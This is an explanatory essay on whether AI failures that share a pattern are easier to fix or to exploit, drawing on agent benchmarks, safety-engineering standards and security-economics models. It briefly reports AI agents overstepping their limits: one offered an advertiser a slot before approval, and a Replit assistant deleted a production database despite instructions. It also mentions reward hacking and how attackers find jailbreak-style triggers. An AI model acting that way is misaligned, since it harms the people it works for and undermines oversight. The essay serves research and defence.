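# Systematic and diffuse AI failures: which are easier to fix, and which are easier to exploit

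## What makes an AI failure systematic or diffuse?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's failures are systematic when they recur whenever an input has a certain feature. For example, an image classifier misses skin cancers on dark skin, or a strong Go program misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. Diffuse failures are scattered across inputs, or across repeated runs of the same system, with no known feature that predicts them.

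Systematic failures may be easier to fix than diffuse ones, because a developer who has found the pattern can gather cases of it and repair them together. They may also be easier to exploit, because an attacker who has learned the pattern can trigger the failure at will. Both could be true of the same flaw, and then much depends on who finds it first and how completely the repair works.

### Repeatable, concentrated, shared

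The word "systematic" covers three properties, and a failure can have some without the others. A failure is repeatable if the same input causes it every time. It is concentrated if the failing inputs share a describable feature and the system fails far more often on inputs with that feature than on inputs without it. It is shared if other copies of the system, or other models, fail on the same inputs. The table gives an everyday example for each combination of repeatable and concentrated.

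| | Concentrated: failing inputs share a describable feature | Not concentrated: no known common feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeatable:** the same input fails every time | A number-plate camera always reads the letter O as a zero | A photo app always mislabels one odd photo |
| **Not repeatable:** the same input fails only sometimes | A car sometimes passes stopped school buses | A chatbot now and then gets a date wrong, then gives the right one on a second try |

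Here a failure counts as systematic when it is concentrated, whether or not it is repeatable. The car, for example, may stop for most buses and drive past a few, so an engineer who replays one encounter may see nothing wrong. But it is easy to say where the failures occur, and this kind of flaw was enough for a recall. Research on image classifiers already uses the word in much this way. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma, Saab and colleagues (2022) applied "systematic errors" to poor performance on important subsets of the data, which they call slices, and looked for slices coherent enough to describe in words. *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines its target as groups of errors that share a well-defined failure mode, and gives melanoma on darker skin as an example.

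Unlike much older software, agents (language models that carry out tasks over many steps) can't be assumed to give the same result each time, because chance affects what they write and do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails on repeated attempts at the same task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent that operates a computer on a user's behalf succeeded at least once in ten tries on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, then, it succeeded on some tries and failed on others.

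*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, shows the same pattern. It placed agents in simulated organizations for a working day and ran each of 100 tasks three times. The best agent, Astra 6.2, succeeded on 68.2% of single runs. It solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% every time, so it failed 16% in all three runs and had mixed results on 34%. If every failure had been repeatable, these three success rates would have been equal. If every run had had an independent 68.2% chance of success, regardless of the task, the agent would have solved about 97% of tasks at least once and 32% every time. The actual figures lie between these extremes.

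In one of the tasks with inconsistent results, the agent acted as a television programming director. In two of three identical runs, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it; in the other run, it passed every check. The failure was intermittent, but it belongs to an identifiable group. Across the eleven models that Barres and colleagues tested, agents passed an average of 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical, but only 61.3% of the checks that required discretion and fairness towards other people. A developer who reran a failed task once and saw it succeed could easily dismiss the failure as noise, and so miss that failures are concentrated in checks of the second kind.

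When two models share a failure, one is less likely to catch the other's mistake. Identical copies share every flaw, so a flaw in one car's software affects the whole fleet. Separately built models also share many failures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on errors when they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more on errors, which is a problem because people would pick those models as checkers.

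Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how such overlap adds up. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With those correlations, the two models in the example would both accept about 2.9% and 2.2% of false claims, respectively. In the tests, pairing models from different families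 instead of the same family reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdict, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Researchers could make all of these measurements without identifying what the shared errors had in common, so a failure can be shared and still be diffuse. Shared failures are also useful to attackers because an attack developed on one model may work on another, which researchers call transfer.

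### The older engineering meaning

Safety engineers were using the word "systematic" long before machine learning reached their products, and they use it differently. Their basic standard is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's rules for safety-related electrical and programmable systems. The 2014 entry for *systematic failure* in Electropedia, the commission's online vocabulary, takes its definition from that standard. It describes a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar can remove. The opposite is a random hardware failure, which occurs at a random time and results from the degradation of a component, according to the standard's definition as quoted in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*. A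 technician can restore a machine with a worn-out relay by fitting a new one. But if the designers forgot that two valves might open together, a new unit of the same design will fail in the same way.

*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out that software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same moment. A user may see such a bug once a month and never manage to reproduce it, but it is still systematic in the engineering sense because its cause lies in the design.

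Systematic failures are also harder to forecast than random ones, although the word "systematic" suggests the opposite. According to a note in IEC 61508, quoted in the thread *Systematic and random error in systems* on a mailing list for safety engineers, failure rates from random hardware failures can be predicted with reasonable accuracy, but those from systematic failures cannot. A manufacturer can estimate how many relays in a thousand will fail within a year, but it has no comparable way to estimate how many design mistakes remain unnoticed.

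Researchers disagree about where a trained model belongs in this scheme. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes treating the model's errors as random failures, because its behaviour is probabilistic, and counting them toward the failure rate that a standard already allows for hardware. The White Paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that learned models have both kinds of error and links them to bias, which is error from wrong assumptions in the learning method, and variance, which is error from sensitivity to small chance variations in the training data. Khlaaf objects to borrowing hardware methods at all, arguing that techniques built for random failures do not uncover the design problems behind systematic ones.

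Treating errors as random is defensible when inputs arrive more or less by chance, because the failure rate in testing then helps predict the rate in use. It is not defensible once somebody chooses the inputs. A model that errs on one image in a million is safe enough for ordinary use, but it can be made to fail every time by someone who has found that image and keeps presenting it. The engineering definition also has a drawback. Almost every error of a trained model, even on a single odd photo, has a fixed cause in its design or training, so nearly all errors would count as systematic. The word would then no longer separate the cases that the two rival claims are about, whereas the concentration of errors does separate them.

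### One pattern or many

Whether failures are concentrated depends on the level at which someone describes them. A dermatologist would see one failure in the classifier that misses melanoma on dark skin. Inside the model, it may be several failures, caused by too few training photos of dark skin, poor exposure in some cameras, and a type of lesion that the training data hardly covered. Retraining on better-exposed photos would then fix only some of the errors, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the pattern had gone. An attacker would have an easier task, because they could use the dermatologist's description to find photos that the classifier still gets wrong.

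Conversely, errors that seem unrelated may have a single cause, such as a step that crops the edges of every image before it reaches the model. Fixing that step would fix all the errors.

Automatic tools for finding slices often run into this problem. They group a model's errors by similarity and then try to name each group. *Domino* produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of its test settings. A plausible name can also mislead. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites earlier findings that a model that does badly on a group found this way often does not do badly on the full set of inputs the name covers. For example, a tool might collect twenty misread photos and label them "snow" when the model reads most snowy photos correctly. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) therefore requires the predictions in a group to be wrong for the same reasons. Its method groups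 errors on which the training data had a similar influence. The user still has to work out which feature of that data caused the errors.

A failure is diffuse if nobody has yet found a feature that predicts it. It can be reclassified as systematic when someone searches more thoroughly or with a different tool.

### Attackers and patches

An adversary is someone who looks for failures in order to cause them. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. An adversary turns a security problem into a safety problem when the failure they provoke hurts someone. A failure's trigger is the feature of the input that causes it. The glossary of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the word more narrowly, for signals that an attacker has planted in a model during training. Here it also covers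 triggers that nobody put there on purpose, such as a stopped school bus.

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find failures before others do. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model misread it, often by a change a person would hardly notice. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

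A patch is any change that aims to remove a known failure, and there are four main kinds. In retraining, developers add examples of the failure to the training data and train the model again. If the examples are attacks, the method is called adversarial training. A filter leaves the model unchanged and blocks suspicious requests or harmful answers. A fixed rule restricts what the system may do whatever the model outputs, as a speed limiter overrides a driver. The last kind changes the surrounding system, for instance by adding a second sensor, a back-up controller or a person who must approve certain actions.

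Safety engineering has counterparts for all four. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024, Bureau of Indian Standards edition), a joint report of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes robust training, monitors on inputs and outputs, a "safety cage" that keeps the system's actions within safe limits, and back-up functions built without AI. It also notes that if the cage's limits are too simple, the system ends up behaving like the limiter and the benefit of using AI is lost. Several models in parallel give better protection if they differ, and the report suggests using separate teams, different training data and different sensors. The overlap that Gorbett and colleagues measured between model families suggests that, for language models at least, choosing a second model from a different family is not enough.

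## Which kind of failure do current AI systems show?

The right fix for a failure depends partly on whether the failure recurs when the model gets the same input again. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, measured this for several language models. The researchers wanted to know whether very capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. In their tests, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from differences between runs.

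### Bias and variance

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times over. Hägele and colleagues instead took finished models and put each question to them at least 30 times. Bias, in this use, is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the spread of its individual answers around that average. Together they make up the error:

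error = bias² + variance

The authors call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

The value is 0 if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are correct on average. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error.

For coding tasks, the calculation is easy to do by hand. Each task has unit tests, small programs that check whether the model's code works. If a test passes in a share p of the runs, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The table applies these formulas to two invented models that each attempt a two-test task ten times. The last three columns average over the two tests.

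| | Test A passes | Test B passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 13% |
| Model 2 | 4 of 10 runs | 4 of 10 runs | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 40% |

Both models fail 60% of their tests, but most of Model 1's failures come from test B, which it never passes. With this way of scoring, error-incoherence is the chance that a new run will pass a test that an earlier run failed. That chance is 13% for Model 1 and 40% for Model 2.

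The formula also implies that error-incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate, p. If a model improves from passing the test 10% of the time to 90%, its error-incoherence also rises from 10% to 90%, even though it fails far less often.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options against the correct answer. They asked the commercial models to give a probability for every option, so that the answers could show uncertainty instead of a single guess. A squared-error measure gave similar patterns.

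### Longer reasoning, larger models, more samples

The team tested three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, along with Qwen3, a family of openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about how an AI would react to things like being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, which the authors chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every run. Models also worked as coding agents on 500 real software problems, and the team ran the whole set 30 times.

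In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Models reason longer about harder questions, so a second comparison used answers to the same question, split at their median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

The correlation between long reasoning and inconsistency does not show that the reasoning causes the inconsistency. Raising the amount of reasoning through the providers' own settings slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone were the cause, error-incoherence should have risen. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that a model is already switching between answers. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation: a short argument can make only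 a few of the options look plausible, while a long one can support more of them. The effect would then come from the questions and not from the models. The correlation holds under either explanation, so a single run of an agent on a long task is a poor guide to the next.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. On those hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance as models grew. The result was clearer in a toy experiment, where small models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the correct target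 sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the model's probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, to about 3% of its original level for groups of 32, while bias stayed the same.

### Repeatable does not mean concentrated

Error-incoherence measures how repeatable failures are, not how concentrated they are. Suppose a booking agent randomly fails on 40% of its attempts to book flights that cross midnight and makes no other mistakes. A rerun would succeed in 60% of the failed cases, so most of the agent's error is variance, even though every failure involves the same kind of flight. The photo app that always mislabels one odd photo has pure bias, but its error has no known pattern. A finding that long tasks produce mostly variance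 therefore doesn't show whether those failures share a trigger.

The name "incoherence" has also misled people. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objected that the paper shifts between its technical definition and the everyday meaning of the word. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of its error is variance, but that doesn't mean it couldn't pursue a harmful goal competently. A broken model that always gives the same answer, meanwhile, counts as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety. The author added that the measure doesn't capture how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single run agree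 with each other.

RobertM also accused the paper of emphasizing model size selectively, since in most experiments coherence stayed the same or increased as models grew. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent, which fits the results. They still regard inconsistent errors as safer in one respect, because a goal that nobody trained a model to pursue is unlikely to stay the same from run to run. That would hinder a harmful plan that many runs had to carry out together, but it offers little protection when a single run can do the damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

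Another objection on the forum was that "incoherence" lumps together failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it received much earlier, and repeating the instruction just before the decision might be enough to fix this. It may act without looking up something it could easily have checked, in which case it needs to learn when to check. Or it may have all the facts and weigh them wrongly, which calls for a change in training. Any of these could show up as variance. If the first is common, many seemingly random failures have a describable trigger, which is a long gap between an instruction and the moment it matters.

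### Do failures cluster?

Schneier and Sanders (2025) addressed concentration more directly in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They argue that language models err at seemingly random times, without clustering around topics, and are as confident when wrong as when right. They contrast this with people, who make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. If Schneier and Sanders are right, most AI failures are diffuse, and a model's confidence would not help find them.

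Schneier and Sanders's essay offers examples rather than measurements, and some of them describe clustered errors. Models tend to guess familiar place names when asked about more exotic locations, and some overlook facts in the middle of long documents. Neither pattern follows a topic, so sorting errors by subject would miss both. Schneier and Sanders add that models seem to overlook less when their training includes more examples of finding information in long texts. Developers reduced that systematic failure by working on the pattern. The failures of discretion and fairness in CoworkerBench also form a cluster that spans subjects.

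### Newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers scored outcome consistency by taking the share p of successful runs for each task and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while the score of an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task approaches 0.04 as the number of runs grows.

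Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency remained low for all models, including the newest. Results varied even though the researchers had switched off deliberate randomness in word choice wherever providers allowed it. They attributed the remaining variation to causes such as rounding and server load. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This agrees with Hägele and colleagues that scale alone does not remove the problem, though the two measures differ. Outcome consistency counts successes as well as failures, so an agent that fails a task every time scores as perfectly consistent on that task.

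Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists overall consistency scores of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. These scores also reflect how much the agent's steps and costs varied, so they may understate or overstate how consistent its results were.

The study also measured predictability, or how well an agent's reported confidence predicts its success. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and reports 80% confidence on all ten is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from this which two to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, so the claim by Schneier and Sanders that models are equally confident when wrong is partly out of date. Discrimination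 improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. So on open-ended work, an agent's confidence is still a weak guide to its individual failures. A developer might still find a feature that predicts them, since the study's measure of predictability covers only the confidence an agent reports.

The CoworkerBench results allow a rough estimate of error-incoherence for a current model, if each whole task counts as one test. Astra 6.2 failed 31.8% of single runs and had mixed results across three runs on 34% of tasks. For a task with mixed results, there is a one-in-three chance that a randomly chosen first run fails and a randomly chosen second one passes. Across all tasks, the chance is 11.3%, which is 36% of the 31.8% failure rate. A second run would therefore pass after about 36% of failures and fail again after about 64%.

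On one set of long office tasks, bias made up most of a leading model's error. This is evidence against assuming that a strong agent's failures on long tasks are mostly random. It does not refute Hägele and colleagues, because it comes from three runs per task and a different scoring method, and because they found that the variance share rises with length, not that it always exceeds half. Current systems show both kinds of error in substantial amounts.

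### What each kind of error permits

If errors are mostly variance, users can reduce them without changing the model. Suppose a model picks the right answer in 70% of independent runs. A majority vote over 11 runs will be right about 92% of the time. Schneier and Sanders recommend a version of this, in which the user asks the same question in slightly different ways and combines the answers. A person would find such repeated questioning too annoying to put up with. Voting makes errors more frequent when they are mostly bias. If the model is right in only 30% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the rest, a vote over 11 runs will be right about 8% of the time.

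Retrying can work with just one good run, provided a check can recognize it. With a perfect check after every run, three attempts would have raised Astra 6.2's success rate from 68.2% to 84.0%. Failed attempts must also do no harm, and Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent's actions in the world are often irreversible. The agent that offered an advertiser a slot without approval could not have taken the offer back by starting again. Attackers can also retry, and they need the system to fail only once.

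Bias has to be corrected in the model, its training data or its instructions. Hägele and colleagues say it can arise because a model's behaviour differs from what its training rewarded, or because the training rewarded the wrong thing. Better training towards the same objective can fix only the first problem. They therefore argue for more research on badly chosen objectives and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its developers did not intend.

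Repeatable errors are easier to study, and their repairs are easier to test. A developer can replay the failing input, change something and immediately see whether the error is gone. If a failure occurs in one run in a hundred, the developer needs 299 runs of the same input to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and as many again after the patch before the absence of failures is good evidence that the patch worked. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* similarly argues that developers can debug and add guardrails for an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not for an equally accurate agent that fails on different tasks each time.

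## In theory, do a few large flaws favour the defender more than many small ones?

In the simplest models of flaw-finding, a few large flaws favour the defender, who usually has the resources to find them first, while many rare flaws favour the attacker, who needs only one that the defender has missed. These models come from research on ordinary software and assume that a defender who finds a flaw can remove it. This assumption often holds only partly for AI models, which reduces the defender's advantage.

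### A million small flaws or one large one

In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker working for the Irish Republican Army wants to break into a British Army computer and can test for 1,000 hours a year. The army's defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

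Together, the million bugs cause one failure per 1,000 hours of testing. In a year, the attacker therefore finds about one bug and the defender about 10,000. That is only 1% of the total, so the defender has a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but the lower figures follow from its inputs and strengthen Anderson's point.) After ten years, the attacker would have about ten bugs, and the defender would have only about a 10% chance of knowing any particular one.

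Suppose the program has the same total failure rate, but all of it comes from one flaw, which turns up once per 1,000 hours. The defender does about 1,140 hours of testing in every hour of calendar time, so on average they find the flaw in just under an hour. If they left it alone, the attacker would have a 63% chance of finding it within a year. If they patched it and the patch cured 90% of the failing cases, the attacker's chance would fall to about 9.5%. Both percentages come from the formula 1 − e^(−rt), which gives the chance that a flaw turns up at least once in t hours if it turns up at a rate of r per hour.

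The table shows some cases between one flaw and a million. The total failure rate and each side's effort are the same in every case, and the defender completely removes every flaw they find.

| Number of flaws | Average testing time to find a given flaw | Chance that the defender has found a given flaw after a year | Chance that the attacker then holds a flaw the defender has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
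| 1 | 1,000 hours | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 1 million hours | almost 100% | less than 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10 million hours | 63% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 100 million hours | 10% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion hours | 1% | 63% |

If the defender did nothing, the attacker's chance of finding a flaw would be 63% in every row, because it depends only on the total failure rate. The number of flaws matters because it determines how much of that total the defender can remove. Even a poor patch for the single large flaw, curing half the cases, would cut the attacker's chance to 39%, while a year spent finding and fixing 10,000 of the million small flaws would barely change it.

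Anderson considered three things that might help the defender. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but then the attacker just needs a hundred volunteers. Designers could make the security-critical part of a system small enough to search completely, but he doubted software companies would, because it would make applications harder to write. Or one fix might remove many bugs. If half of them are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data, a new compiler might prevent all 500,000, about 50 times as many as the defender finds in a year.

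In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, who now works for Anthropic, describes helping a team with an old web application in which two kinds of mistake caused more than 90% of the vulnerabilities. One was that the program pasted text from users straight into its database commands. Thousands of vulnerabilities came from this mistake, so they can be counted as one large flaw. The team wrote one function that handled such text safely, instead of reviewing every command. They then switched the whole program over to it and set up an automatic check to reject any code that bypassed it. This removed the vulnerabilities in a week or two, and they didn't come back.

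### How quickly flaws run out

In most programs, some flaws turn up constantly and others almost never, and testers find the frequent ones first. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, a paper from the following year, worked out how the failure rate then falls. If flaw i turns up at a rate of εᵢ per hour of testing, the chance that nobody has found it after t hours is e^(−εᵢt). The remaining failure rate is therefore

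E(t) = Σ εᵢe^(−εᵢt) ≈ K/t,

where K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. After t hours, testers have probably found any flaw that turns up much more often than once in t hours, and a much rarer flaw adds little to the failure rate. Most of the remaining failures come from flaws in between. No single flaw can contribute more than about 0.37/t, so the total has to fall at least roughly in line with t. Anderson argues that in large systems it stays close to K/t over a wide range of testing times.

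An attacker who starts after the defender has tested for t hours will need about t/K hours to find a flaw, where K roughly measures how many flaws there are at each level of rarity. If the defender has tested for 10 million hours and K is 1,000, the attacker needs about 10,000 hours, or ten years at the pace of Anderson's example. If K is 10, the attacker needs about a million hours. The formula also implies that each tenfold increase in testing turns up about as many new flaws as the last one did, so a steady stream of new finds doesn't show that the number of flaws is unlimited.

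Anderson used this result to address a long dispute about whether publishing a program's source code helps defenders or attackers more. He concluded that, in ideal conditions, it helps both equally. If hiding the code makes every flaw seven times harder to find, the defender's testing removes fewer flaws, but the attacker takes seven times as long to find each one that remains, and the two effects cancel out. They don't cancel out if hiding the code hinders only one side. A company's own testers can read the code while outsiders can't, but Anderson expected this advantage to fade quickly, because a few dozen employees do far less testing than tens of thousands of outside users.

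Patching a flaw protects people from attackers only if attackers would otherwise have found it too. When two parties find the same flaw independently, researchers call it rediscovery. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), pointed out that announcing a flaw along with its patch also tells attackers about it, and many users are slow to install patches. The announcement reduces the expected harm only if

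p(C_private + C_public) > C_public.

Here p is the chance that attackers would rediscover the flaw. C_private is the harm they would do while only they knew about it, and C_public is the harm they would do once it became public. If secret use would do half as much harm as public use, p has to be above two thirds. Anderson's attacker has about a one-in-a-million chance per year of rediscovering any given one of the million bugs. For the single large flaw, the chance is 63% in the first year and approaches certainty over time.

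To estimate p for real software, Rescorla analysed more than a thousand vulnerabilities from a US government database and checked whether people found fewer of them as programs aged. He saw no clear decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. When he grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even an analysis that deliberately favoured a decline implied that half of a program's flaws would still be undiscovered after about three years (the paper gives this half-life as both 2.5 and 3.5 years, and its fitted curve implies 2.8). Rescorla warned that the data were poor and that he couldn't measure how hard people were searching. His doubts applied only to routine reports of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and he thought research into new kinds might well be worthwhile.

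The security expert Bruce Schneier asked in 2014 whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If a program has six, fixing one is real progress, but if it has six thousand, nobody will notice the difference. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested finding out with a method that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. They catch some frogs, mark them, release them and later see how many of a second catch have marks. For software, two teams search independently and find n₁ and n₂ flaws, of which m are the same. The estimated total is then

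N = n₁n₂/m.

If one team finds 50 flaws and another finds 40, with 20 in common, they would estimate a total of 100. If only two were in common, they would estimate 1,000. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the estimate is too low.

Schneier's question also treats all flaws as equally important. If one systematic failure causes most of a system's errors, fixing it is worthwhile even when thousands of other flaws remain.

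### When more searching helps the defender

Better tools allow both sides to search more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled who gains when they do. They measured the attacker's success by the number of "zero days", meaning flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, independently of each other. The expected number of zero days is

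A × (N − D)/N.

In a system with ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5, because the two sides have mostly been finding different flaws. It falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

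A system with one large flaw passes that halfway point almost immediately, but in Anderson's million-bug program, the defender would need about 69 years to find half of the bugs. Passing the halfway point doesn't make a system safe. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side has found 99% of them, the attacker still has about ten zero days and may need only one.

The model assumes that developers add no new flaws and that each side keeps finding flaws at a steady rate until none are left. In reality, the last flaws usually take longest to find, so the number of zero days would fall more slowly than in the model. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to their assumptions do not change the basic pattern.

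They also considered automated tools. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits, because a flaw that both sides know about is no longer a zero day. They thought automation could help either side in the short term, but would clearly favour defenders in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than developers introduced new ones.

### What the models assume

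One assumption in these models is that both sides search the same way. Anderson noted that testers have different habits and skills, so a program that seems reliable after one person tests it at length may quickly fail for another. Volunteers also tend to fix the problems that annoy them, while a hostile government can concentrate on a component few people look at. An attacker who searches where the defender hasn't will do better than the models predict.

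An attacker who knows the pattern behind a flaw can also search more efficiently. After a patch that cures nine tenths of the cases of the single large flaw, a random search would find one of the remaining cases about once in 10,000 hours. If those cases all share a feature that occurs in one input out of a hundred, an attacker who knows this can test only inputs with that feature and will find a failure about once in 100 hours. The chance of success within a year then rises from 9.5% to almost 100%. The defender can search the same way, but has to cure nearly all the remaining cases, while the attacker needs to find only one.

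The one-flaw example also assumes that the defender starts searching at least as early as the attacker. If a developer never thinks to test for a certain kind of failure, attackers have as much time as they want to find it. Even after the developer releases a patch, users who haven't installed it remain exposed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack. This leaves less time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack.

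The assumption that fits AI models worst is that a defender who finds a flaw removes it. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a report for the research institute RAND by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), describes 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI and concludes that many are only partially patchable. Many come from the training data, the model's design or the goals set in training, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct, and the same weakness can persist across versions of a model. The report recommends treating some of these weaknesses as permanent risks and managing them with monitoring and limits on how people use the system.

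Four years earlier, *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had made a similar assessment. It describes a competition to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples. The winning defence needed extra training on over a billion images and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 79% to 62%, and altered images still fooled the classifier more than half the time. Fixing one weakness can also make another worse. For example, making it harder to hide a tank from a classifier may make it easier to trick the classifier into detecting a tank that isn't there. Cost can also rule out a repair. OpenAI left a bug in its language model GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

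Lohn and Hoffman also note, as a reason for optimism, that attacks on machine-learning systems were often unreliable outside the laboratory. A pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from a classifier, for example, could fail if a single video frame showed it from the wrong angle.

Developers also can't fix a flaw if nobody tells them about it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

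### Do flaws in ordinary software run out?

In 2026, AI tools greatly increased the search for flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with its model Claude Mythos Preview. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic withheld most of the details to protect users, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called this lack of openness a big problem.

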